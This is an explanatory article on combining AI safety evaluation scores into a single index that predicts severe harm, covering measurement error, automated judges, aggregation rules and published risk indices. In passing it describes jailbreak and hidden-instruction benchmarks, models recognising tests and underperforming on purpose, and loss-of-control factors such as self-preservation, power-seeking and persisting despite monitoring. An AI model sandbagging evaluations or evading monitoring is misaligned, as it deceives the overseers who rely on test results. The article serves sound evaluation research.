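# Combining AI evaluation scores into one index that predicts severe harm

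## What the index is meant to predict

An AI evaluation is a standardised test of an AI model. Testers give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, grade its responses, and combine the grades into an evaluation score for that test. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes and independent researchers run more. A model can have dozens of scores, on matters as different as skill in mathematics and readiness to help with a crime, and each is partly unreliable. People who decide whether to release, buy or regulate the model would prefer a single number, above all one that rises before severe harm occurs.

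The index is calculated from a table of scores, with one row per model (or per model and period, if testers repeat the tests) and one column per evaluation. The excerpt below is from a real table for AIR 2024, a benchmark (a public, reusable evaluation), reprinted in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026). Each entry is the share of harmful requests that the model refused, so higher is safer. The models date from 2024 and serve only as an illustration.

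| Model | Self-harm | Hate and toxicity | Sexual content | Violence and extremism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.978 | 0.910 | 0.688 | 0.828 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 0.900 | 0.822 | 0.802 | 0.793 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.844 | 0.860 | 0.653 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4o | 0.811 | 0.682 | 0.500 | 0.489 |

An index is a function that turns one row of this table into one number. If the row is x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₚ), where p is the number of evaluations, then the index is I = h(x) for some rule h. The simplest rule is a weighted sum, I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ. With equal weights, Claude 3 Opus scores 0.85, Llama 3 Instruct 0.83, GPT-4 Turbo 0.76 and GPT-4o 0.62. Existing capability indices are more elaborate functions of the same kind.

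### Summarising, ranking and predicting

Whether 0.85 is a good index value for Claude 3 Opus depends on what the index is for. If it is meant to summarise the scores, it succeeds when a reader could reconstruct most of a model's scores from its index value. If it is meant to rank models, only their order matters. If it is meant to predict harm, it succeeds only if an observer can learn something from its value today about the harm that models later cause.

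Even the small table above shows that these jobs differ. Yu and colleagues multiplied each model's failure rate (one minus the refusal rate) by how often people make that kind of request in WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. Sexual content makes up 5.9% of the queries, violence and extremism 0.8%, hate 0.14% and self-harm 0.05%. A model that refuses 90% of requests in each of the two largest categories has the same failure rate in both, but it answers over seven times as many requests for sexual content as for violence and extremism.

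Yu and colleagues remark that this reweighting preserves the ranking of the models, which is true within a single category but not necessarily across categories. Adding up the four products gives about 14 unrefused harmful requests per 1,000 queries for Llama 3 Instruct, 20 for Claude 3 Opus, 23 for GPT-4 Turbo and 34 for GPT-4o. Llama 3 Instruct now ranks ahead of Claude 3 Opus, which had the better plain average. The figures are rough because, as Yu and colleagues caution, WildChat's users are not a random sample of any population, but the reversal requires only that some requests be much more common than others.

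Even an index that ranks every model correctly by harmfulness might not predict how much harm each will do. The ranking could be the same whether the worst model will cost the public a thousand dollars or a billion. An index that does predict harm well might use only two of forty evaluation scores, which would make it a poor summary of the other thirty-eight.

### What harm depends on besides the scores

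Evaluations measure either capabilities or propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Its battery covers 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power and Machiavellianism. The refusal rates above also measure a propensity, since they record what a model does with a request, not whether it has the knowledge to fulfil it.

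The two kinds of score behave differently, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into a formula. Let θ be the model's level on some trait and let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. For a capability, the probability of success on a task of difficulty b is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where a sets how steep the climb is. More capability never hurts. For a propensity, a task has a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and the probability is

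P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)),

where A scales the peak to 1. The curve is a hill. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15), and a reckless agent misses it just as a timid one does.

The hill-shaped curve describes success at tasks, and whether harm follows a similar curve is an open question. Using a weighted sum of propensity scores means assuming that it does not, because every increase in a given score moves the index in the same direction.

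Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also found that capabilities and propensities together predicted a model's results on tasks better than either did alone, though the gain depended on the setting. It appeared, for instance, when the propensity was overclaiming (answering without the necessary knowledge) and half the questions had no answer in the accompanying text. An index that leaves out one kind of score therefore risks losing information, although the experiments tested predictions of task performance, not harm.

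Harm also depends on exposure and safeguards, which lie outside the model. Exposure is how much people use the model, and with what access, during the period when incidents are counted. Safeguards include content filters, monitoring and limits on who may use the model. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies to consider a model's propensities and "affordances", such as access to tools, as well as its capabilities.

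A rough calculation by Yu and colleagues gives an idea of how much these outside factors can matter. They estimated what copyright violations might cost a chatbot platform with 1,000 daily users, rounding every factor to a power of ten:

- An attack on the model's copyright safeguards succeeds about 1 time in 100 (the benchmark figure for GPT-4 Turbo was 0.6%).
- About 1 query in 100 contains such an attack.
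- About 1 alleged infringement in 1,000 ends in a court case.
- Users send about 3.65 million queries a year.
- A typical award is about $31,600.

The product is on the order of $10,000 a year. Only the attack success rate comes from an evaluation. If the platform grew to 10,000 users, the expected loss would grow tenfold, but the evaluation scores would not change.

Safeguards are a subtler problem because developers choose them in response to the scores. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If those safeguards work, the models with the most alarming scores may cause little recorded harm. An analyst who compared scores with harm but ignored the safeguards would wrongly conclude that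 the scores did not indicate danger.

Test results have a poor record as forecasts, even leaving aside exposure and safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in practice. They cite an experiment in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores nevertheless stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. In a set of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Both cases concern frequent and mostly moderate failures, so they do not prove that scores are useless for predicting rare disasters, but common failures should be easier to predict.

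### Tail harm

Let y be the total harm that a model causes in a fixed period, in a fixed unit such as dollars or lives. Nobody knows y in advance, so it has a distribution: many periods with little or no harm, a few with a great deal. Tail harm is harm in the rare, severe end of that distribution. To make this exact, an analyst picks a threshold u that y exceeds only rarely, and counts as tail harm any outcome with y > u. (For harm the tail of interest is the upper one; for economic growth, where low values are the bad ones, it is the lower.)

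The definition doesn't specify the type of harm, the unit, the period or the threshold, so the analyst has to choose them before fitting any model. The European code is a starting point for choosing the type of harm. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires providers to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

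"Predicting the tail" can then mean any of three things, which discussions of AI risk often run together:

- the probability of a severe event, P(y > u);
- a high quantile of harm, Q(τ), the smallest value that y stays at or below with probability at least τ (with τ = 0.9, nine periods in ten turn out no worse than this);
- the expected size of harm beyond the threshold, E[y | y > u], the average over the severe outcomes alone.

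In finance, a quantile of losses goes by the name of value-at-risk, and the average loss beyond it is the expected shortfall.

Suppose that Model A causes $200 million of damage with a probability of 5% in any year, and otherwise none. Model B causes $1,000 million with a probability of 1%, and otherwise none. The average is $10 million a year for both. With the threshold at $100 million, the rest looks like this:

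| | Model A | Model B | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm | $10 million | $10 million | neither |
| Probability of a severe event | 5% | 1% | A |
| 0.90 quantile | $0 | $0 | neither |
| 0.98 quantile | $200 million | $0 | A |
| 0.995 quantile | $200 million | $1,000 million | B |
| Expected size beyond the threshold | $200 million | $1,000 million | B |

An index that perfectly predicted average harm would give these two models the same value. One that predicted the probability of a severe event would rank A higher, and one that predicted the size of severe events would rank B higher. The ranking by quantile depends on τ, because a quantile doesn't reflect events with probability below 1 − τ. At τ = 0.90, it leaves out both disasters. Someone who wants to prevent any severe event has reason to watch A, while an insurer who could survive a loss of $200 million but not of $1,000 million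 should worry about B.

Averages can also mislead when the distribution has a long tail, as in the copyright calculation. Its "typical" award of $31,600 is the midpoint of 202 American awards on a logarithmic scale, and the range within two standard deviations of that midpoint is $345 to $2.9 million. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, a few enormous awards pull their true average up to about thirteen times the midpoint. The expected cost would then be closer to $100,000 a year than to $10,000.

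Existing evaluations provide little information about severity. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify their levels on principled grounds. An index built from pass/fail rates can reflect how often a model fails, but measuring how severe those failures are requires another source of data.

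### The problem in symbols

A latent factor is an unobserved quantity that, by assumption, drives several scores at once. Suppose that one such factor, f, drives both the scores and the harm. A model's inclination to pursue a goal by forbidden means might be an example. Suppose also that a nuisance factor, g, moves many of the scores together but has no bearing on the harm. Bengio and colleagues note that multiple-choice tests let models find correct answers by shortcuts; a knack for such shortcuts would lift every score in that format and might make no difference to anyone's safety. Score number j is then

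xⱼ = λⱼf + γⱼg + eⱼ,

where λⱼ and γⱼ are the strengths with which the two factors act on that score and eⱼ is error peculiar to it. Harm arrives later. With exposure and safeguards held fixed, its quantiles depend on f alone:

Q(τ) = α(τ) + β(τ)f.

The task is to find a rule h such that I = h(x) varies with f but not with g, neither of which is observed. (Where exposure and safeguards differ between models, the equation for harm must include them as further variables.) An analyst cannot tell from the scores alone which factor is which. If g affects more of the scores, or affects them more strongly, the most prominent pattern in the score table will reflect g, and an index that captures this pattern will summarise the table well but fail to predict harm. To tell the two factors apart, the analyst needs either data on y or some outside reason to believe that a particular evaluation reflects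 f.

Finance faced this problem after the crisis of 2007–2009. Researchers proposed many measures of systemic risk, the danger that distress among financial firms drags down the whole economy, but had no clear criterion for judging them. In *Systemic Risk and the Macroeconomy*, Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2015) treated 19 of these measures as imperfect readings of one unobserved factor and asked how to extract from them whatever also drives the worst economic outcomes.

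## How unreliable evaluation scores are, and what averaging repairs

An evaluation score can mislead because it would change if the tester reran the test, a problem called low reliability in psychometrics, the science of mental testing. A score that repeats perfectly can still mislead if it has low validity, meaning that it measures something other than what it is named for.

The difference shows in the equation for a score, xⱼ = λⱼf + γⱼg + eⱼ, where f drives harm, g is the nuisance factor and eⱼ is error. Suppose that the three are uncorrelated, that f and g each have variance 1, and that eⱼ changes from one run to the next. Then

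reliability = (λⱼ² + γⱼ²) / (λⱼ² + γⱼ² + Var(eⱼ)).

The nuisance factor raises reliability because it affects every run in the same way. With λⱼ² = 0.2, γⱼ² = 0.7 and Var(eⱼ) = 0.1, reliability is 0.9, but only 20% of the variance is related to harm.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured reliability by having models choose between a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. The sure payment at which a model switches between the two is its certainty equivalent, about 10 tokens for a model that maximises expected value. They asked the identical question 50 times to test whether the answer repeats (test-retest reliability), and reworded it or changed its layout to test whether equivalent versions get the same answer (parallel-forms reliability). Both kinds of reliability improved over five generations of OpenAI models, with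 a few exceptions among the smaller ones.

Among current models, the standard deviation across repeats was below 0.04 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but 0.31 for Claude Opus 5. The paper's text calls Claude Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but a lower standard deviation means steadier answers, so by the paper's own figures it is the least stable. Steady answers do not show that the test is valid. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that choices between lotteries may not predict whether a model will take risks in real work, such as violating safety rules.

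### Where the errors come from

The simplest source of error is a short test. If a model passes each of n independent items with probability p, the standard error of its pass rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.5, that is 5 percentage points for 100 items and 2.2 for 500. Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, often have fewer items. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) repeated a 64-task evaluation three times for two models and found standard deviations of up to 4.3 points. Scores on single items are less reliable than totals. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one coding agent gave mixed results on 16 of 32 test points, yet the standard deviation of its overall score was 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

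Grading adds its own error. Most open-ended safety tests use another language model as judge because human graders cost too much. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human labels for 6,642 responses to harmful requests, many of them produced by attacks designed to get past a model's safeguards. An automated judge had flagged all 6,642 responses as harmful, but human labellers considered only 1,437 harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample. The flagged responses are harder to grade than ordinary ones, so judges may be more accurate on other responses. Their accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that they recognise explicit harm such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

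Even correct grades can produce a misleading score if the scoring rule is poor. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit from July 2026, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, shows a model 571 records of an agent's actions and asks whether each is safe or unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

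F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Of the 571 records, 301 are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets the following result:

- It catches all 301 unsafe records, so its recall is 1.
- Of its 571 verdicts, 301 are correct, so its precision is 301/571 = 0.527.
- Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

Five of the 21 models with usable answers scored lower than this, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could to some extent distinguish unsafe records from harmless ones. They scored lower because F1 doesn't count the harmless records that a model correctly clears. The model o3-mini cleared 97% of them and still scored only 0.702. If a share π of the records is unsafe, answering "unsafe" every time produces an F1 score of 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.95 when 90% of the records are unsafe. The balanced accuracy of that constant answer, which averages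 the share of unsafe records caught and the share of harmless ones cleared, is 0.5.

Two of the other benchmarks have scoring problems. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes and counts the unfinished part as safety, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and its usual score ignores unusable outputs. Llama 3.1 8B gave usable outputs on only 116 of 300 items and resisted 32% of the attacks on those items. Over all 300, the figure would be 12% if unusable outputs counted as successful attacks and 74% if they counted as safe.

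Test questions may also appear in a model's training data. Yu and colleagues point out that developers train on ever more of the internet, which increasingly includes questions that testers meant to hold back. A model trained on these questions may recall the answers, or may have learned to refuse those exact requests, without behaving differently elsewhere.

Other tests are saturated, meaning nearly every model gets nearly full marks. The remaining differences between models are small, and error makes up a larger share of them. Wang and colleagues found this with a jailbreak test, which uses prompts designed to get models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. With a single standard prompt, 11 of 22 models refused every request. When scores were averaged over three such prompts, no model had a perfect score.

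Finally, a low score on a dangerous task may reflect the testing more than the model. Getting a model's best performance, known as elicitation, takes good prompts, suitable tools and enough time. According to *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), leading developers typically give outside evaluators little time with new systems. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently, for instance by underperforming on purpose. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a study of 192 models, includes a check for the unusual answer patterns that such behaviour can leave.

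### Reliable scores that disagree

Three of the four benchmarks in the audit by Wang and colleagues scored the same 18 models. Here are four of those models, scored from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. Specificity is the share of harmless records that a model correctly clears.

| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent robustness | AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
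| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the worst specificity on R-Judge. A shortage of test items is unlikely to explain this disagreement. When Wang and colleagues split each test's items into random halves, the halves ranked the models almost identically, with reliabilities of at least 0.96 after correction for test length. This method cannot detect errors that affect both halves, such as a biased judge or an unusual run, and each model took each test only once. But the benchmarks most likely disagree because they measure different behaviours: recognising danger in someone else's actions, resisting hidden instructions and declining harmful tasks. Each may be valid for its own purpose, but none works alone as a general safety score.

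Correlations between scores are even less reliable when few models have been tested. In the audit, the rank correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −0.64 with seven models but +0.02 with 18. (A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.) Among the first seven, models that were better at clearing harmless actions seemed to be worse at declining harmful tasks, and an index weighted using only those models would have built in this apparent trade-off between caution and usefulness. In random groups of seven drawn from the 18, a quarter of the correlations were at least 0.5 in absolute value. The +0.02 is also uncertain, since leaving out a single developer's models can move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

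The agreement between AgentHarm safety and the jailbreak test held up better. Their correlation across 19 models was +0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge, and resampling the developers gave a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so their scores should agree. Both also use graders from OpenAI, which could have inflated the correlation, but replacing AgentHarm's score with refusal rates graded by Google's Gemini lowered it only to +0.67.

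### Scores that do not match their names

The review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues suggests that validity problems are widespread. It found that 170 (81%) test only known risks with predetermined triggers, and just two test for wholly unforeseen behaviour. It also found that 68% use isolated single exchanges, although people often use AI systems over long conversations or as agents. Only 38% have definitions or measures based on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Almost all (94%) come with an acknowledgement of uncertainty, but it is typically a disclaimer.

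The review also distinguishes precision, the stability of repeated measurements, from accuracy, their closeness to the true value. Many benchmarks report the spread of their scores, which measures only precision. The "true value" is usually an automated judge's rating that nobody has checked against real-world harm, so halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm to users.

A benchmark may not measure a single thing. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for a single tendency to refuse harmful requests in HELM Safety, a public model comparison run from Stanford University. Of the four datasets that might measure this tendency, three were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%, which left enough variation to analyse across 81 models and 398 requests.

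If one trait explained the answers, a statistical model with one ability per AI model should predict them about as well as a model with several. Stewart and colleagues fitted both kinds using item response theory, which estimates test-takers' abilities and the difficulty of items together. They measured the error on answers left out of the fitting using log-loss, where lower is better. The best one-ability model scored 0.322, while a model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text scored 0.258. The copyright items differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a text depends on having memorised it. Without the copyright items, separating direct from embedded requests still reduced the error, but by much less (from 0.293 to 0.278).

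The single score also distorted comparisons between developers. Among models with the same estimated ability to refuse, those from OpenAI and Anthropic passed 13 items at different rates. When the researchers instead matched models on a separate ability for each of the three kinds of request, only one item still showed a difference. Some of the 13 differences may still be real, because the separate abilities were estimated from the same items being compared, and matching on them can hide true differences between developers. The comparison also included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models.

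### What averaging removes

Averaging several scores is the usual remedy for noise. Suppose that N scores all measure the same quantity t, so that xⱼ = t + eⱼ. Each error has mean zero and variance s², and any two errors have correlation r. The error of the average is (e₁ + … + e_N)/N, and its variance is 1/N² times the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of rs², which gives

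Var(error of the mean) = [Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²]/N² = s²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N.

With s² = 1, r = 0.3 and N = 10, this is (1 + 2.7)/10 = 0.37. As N grows, it falls toward rs², here 0.3, but never below it. The table shows the remaining error variance for other cases.

| Number of scores | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
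| 40 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Averaging evaluation scores cancels out their independent errors but not the error they share, however many scores are included. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, going from 10 scores to 40 makes the average only slightly more accurate. An average of five scores whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 is more accurate than an average of any number at 0.3, so an analyst gains more from adding evaluations that fail in different ways than from adding more of the same kind.

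Averaging repeated runs of one test reduces the independent part of the error. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), single runs of a safety test on models with their safeguards intact typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while nine-run averages differed from it by 0.9 points. The second figure overstates the benefit of averaging because the nine runs are among the ten. Leaving out one run moves the average by exactly a ninth of that run's distance from the ten-run average, and 8.3/9 is about 0.9. If errors are independent, a nine-run average would typically be about 3 points from the test's long-run average. Averaging also does nothing about a fault that is present in every run.

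Several features of AI testing could plausibly make errors shared:

- **Judges.** Different evaluations may use the same judge, or judges with the same blind spots.
- **Format.** Multiple-choice tests can all reward the same shortcuts.
- **Elicitation.** One team may run every test with the same weak prompts, tools and time limits.
- **Training data.** A developer that trains on large parts of the web may take in the questions of many public benchmarks at once.
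- **Recognition of tests.** A model that behaves better under testing does so in many evaluations.

The most direct evidence of shared errors comes from judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no clear correlation with human ratings even after averaging several judges' scores, and for some kinds of request the judges were almost unanimous and wrong. The researchers also checked individual judges on responses that all the other judges had misgraded. If the errors were independent, a judge would be about as accurate on these responses as on the rest. But one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% and another's from 59% to 30%. Shared training habits may be part of the reason. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety departed from their prior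 assumptions.

### How error flattens a regression

Error in the scores also distorts any estimate of how strongly they relate to harm. Let harm follow y = α + βf + u, where u stands for all other influences. In place of f, the analyst uses a noisy score x = f + e, with e unrelated to f and u. The slope in a linear regression of y on x is then, on average in large samples,

Cov(x, y)/Var(x) = β × Var(f)/(Var(f) + Var(e)).

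The fraction is the reliability of x as a measure of f. If it is 0.6, the estimated slope is 0.6β, which is 40% too small. This shrinkage is called attenuation. If each additional point of f adds $10 million to expected harm, the regression estimate is $6 million. This happens because models with extreme scores got them partly by luck, so the harm they cause differs less than their scores do.

Averaging reduces attenuation only to the extent that it reduces error. For example, a score with Var(f) = 1.5 and Var(e) = 1 has a reliability of 0.6. If the errors of ten such scores correlate at r = 0.3, the average has an error variance of 0.37 and a reliability of 1.5/1.87 = 0.80, so the slope is still 20% too small. It would be 6% too small if the errors were independent.

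The flatter slope is the right one for forecasting harm from the same kind of score, because it accounts for the noise in the next score too. It becomes misleading when an analyst treats it as the effect of f itself or applies it to scores with a different reliability. The second mistake can easily happen in AI testing, where newer models may answer more steadily and older tests become saturated.

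Dividing the slope by the reliability corrects it if the reliability estimate treats the nuisance factor as error. A split-half reliability of 0.96 would raise the slope by only about 4%, but it counts the nuisance factor as signal, so the true attenuation could be far greater. *Measured or Real?* (2026), which examines when such corrections are justified for measurements made with AI models, notes that earlier studies of random variation in training and benchmarks did not report reliability across runs or prompts. No simple correction exists for a regression with several noisy scores, because error in one score can raise or lower the coefficients of the others.

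### How missed detections pull an index down

So far the errors have had an average of zero. Tests for dangerous capabilities are different, because a success proves that the model can do something, while a failure may only mean that the test missed it. Bova and colleagues describe the consequences in a theoretical model. They place danger on a single scale and take as the estimate the highest level that any test detects. Let d be the model's true level and k the rate at which tests detect danger, per unit of the scale. For the estimate to be no higher than some level z, every test between z and d has to miss. With a constant k, the probability of this is

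P(estimate ≤ z) = exp(−k(d − z)).

Once d is well above zero, the estimate is too low by 1/k on average, which is two units at k = 0.5. If ten evaluations are each two units too low on average, their mean will also be two units too low on average.

The same formula gives the chance of missing a dangerous model altogether. Suppose regulators want to know when a model passes level 5, and its true level is 10. With k = 0.5 throughout, the probability that the tests miss this is exp(−0.5 × 5), or 8%. If testers have few tests for severe dangers, so that k drops to 0.1 above level 6, the probability rises to exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or 41%. Bova and colleagues give several reasons to expect such a drop, including that competition leaves little time and money for building harder tests and that more capable models may have incentives to underperform in them.

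Automated judges can exaggerate danger, so the assumption that tests never raise a false alarm does not fit the evaluations they grade. But where misses are much more common than false alarms, a drop in the detection rate brings scores at the top of the scale closer together. With the same two detection rates, the average estimate is about 4.1 for a model at level 6 and about 5.4 for a model at level 10. A four-unit difference in danger shrinks to 1.3 units in the score, and the understatement is largest for the most dangerous models.

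## Combining scores without data on harm

An analyst with no data on harm can still build an index. The simplest way is to choose a formula by judgement, as a teacher decides how much each exam counts towards a grade. The alternative is unsupervised reduction, which derives the weights from how the scores vary together across models. Either way, anything the index implies about harm comes from the choice of tests and formula.

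### Mean, product and maximum

Suppose two models each have three risk scores between 0 and 1, where higher is riskier. The "even" model scores (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the "uneven" one scores (0.95, 0.5, 0.05).

| Rule | Even model | Uneven model | Riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |
| Product | 0.125 | 0.024 | even |
| Maximum | 0.50 | 0.95 | uneven |

In a mean, a low score on one test offsets a high score on another. This suits harms that arise separately and add up, provided a point on each test represents the same amount of harm.

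Multiplying the scores suits harm that needs several conditions at once. If the three scores are the probabilities of three independent conditions, all necessary, their product is the probability of harm. The uneven model is then safer because its third condition almost never holds.

The maximum suits harm that a single weakness is enough to cause. A similar index is the probability that at least one of three independent routes leads to harm, 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃). This is 0.875 for the even model and 0.976 for the uneven one. It ranks the two models in the same order as the maximum does, but it also depends on the two lower scores.

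Multiplying safety scores instead of risk scores can reverse the ranking. Subtracting each risk score from 1 gives safety scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for the first model and (0.05, 0.5, 0.95) for the second. The products are again 0.125 and 0.024, but a lower product now means more risk, so the second model ranks as riskier. Multiplying risk scores makes sense if harm requires every weakness, and multiplying safety scores makes sense if any one weakness is enough.

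Errors in the scores affect the three rules differently. Averaging partly cancels independent errors, but the maximum tends to select a score with a large upward error. If ten tests measure the same quantity with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation s, the highest reading is about 1.5s too high on average. But if tests underestimate danger much more often than they overestimate it, the highest reading is likely to be the closest to the truth. The product compounds errors in the same direction. If each of three factors is 20% too low, the product is about 49% too low.

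The product also depends on where each scale has its zero. Suppose one model scores 0.3 on a four-option multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and 0.9 on a test of willingness to misuse it, while another scores 0.5 on both. The products are 0.27 and 0.25. But random guessing earns 0.25 on the first test. If the analyst rescales that test so that guessing counts as zero, the knowledge scores become 0.07 and 0.33, the products become 0.06 and 0.17, and the ranking reverses.

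### Indices with chosen formulas

The Risk Index of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, is a plain average. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, it combines six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. They cover:

- help with biology questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses;
- resistance of agents to jailbreaks;
- overconfidence on difficult academic questions;
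- false answers given under pressure;
- strategic deception in text-based scenarios;
- harmful actions in text-based adventure games.

At the launch in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro, which led the same organisation's capability rankings, came ninth. Under this formula, a ten-point drop in overconfidence on academic questions offsets a ten-point rise in help with dangerous biology. Even with equal weights, if one test separates the models by 60 points and another by 5, the first largely decides the ranking.

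Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform publishes separate Risk Indices for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, each based on a capability score and a safety score. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the record high rose by 17% for chemical risks, 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks and 50% for loss of control. The platform also identifies the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. This comparison needs no weights, and the riskiest model on any index that rises with capability and falls with safety will be in that group.

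Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, let users choose the rule. Their Systemic Risk Index covers the four risks that the European code of practice requires providers to assess, although it comes from a research group called EuroSafeAI and not from an EU body. It scores 18 models from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, using 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. Each model sees an item in several altered forms, such as a paraphrase, a change of tone and a simulated workplace scenario. The user can view the average over these forms or a worst case, which takes the model's lowest score on each item and then averages over the items. Here are five of the models:

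| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 83.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B have the same average, but their worst-case scores are more than 14 points apart. The gap reflects how consistently each model handles different forms of the same item. A model that passes 90% of items in every form and fails the other 10% in every form would score 90 on both measures. A model that has an independent 10% chance of failing each of an item's five forms would also average 90, but its worst-case score would be about 59 (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Adding forms can lower a worst-case score but never raise it, so scores from tests with different numbers of forms are not comparable. Some of the low scores may also come from faulty rewriting. A human rater found that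 83% of sampled rewrites preserved the original harm, but only 67% of those involving manipulation did.

The dashboard also has a slider for the influence of capability. If s is the safety score, c is a capability score from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite of capability tests) and w is the weight on capability, then

score(w) = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w.

This index is a weighted geometric mean of safety (s) and lack of capability (100 − c), where w is the weight on lack of capability. Suppose one model has s = 80 and c = 50, and a less safe but weaker model has s = 60 and c = 20. At w = 0 they score 80 and 60, but at w = 0.5 they score 63 and 69. The weaker model ranks as safer once w exceeds about 0.38. The ranking therefore depends on w, which is chosen without data on harm.

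Higher values of both factors mean greater safety, so a poor value on either one is enough to produce a poor score. With any positive w, a perfectly safe model with a capability of 100 scores 0, the worst possible score, whereas an index that multiplied capability by the propensity to cause harm would give it the best possible score. Emmerson and colleagues present the slider as a way to explore assumptions. In their survey of 21 users, only 10 reported understanding what the score does not represent.

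Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, do multiply risk factors. Their score is

LoC = M × C × E,

where M is misaligned motive (pursuing aims that diverge from human intent), C is the capability to cause harm and E is the ability to persist despite monitoring. Each factor is an average of several aspects. Motive, for example, covers curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias towards AI interests and sycophancy, which means seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety. The formula therefore allows a low score to offset a high one within a factor but requires all three factors for a high total.

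Across 13 models, the scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. These look low partly because each score is the product of three fractions. A model with 0.55 on every factor would score 0.17, and one with 0.39 would score 0.06. Models with equal scores can also have different problems, as Qwen3-14B and MiniMax-M2.5 did.

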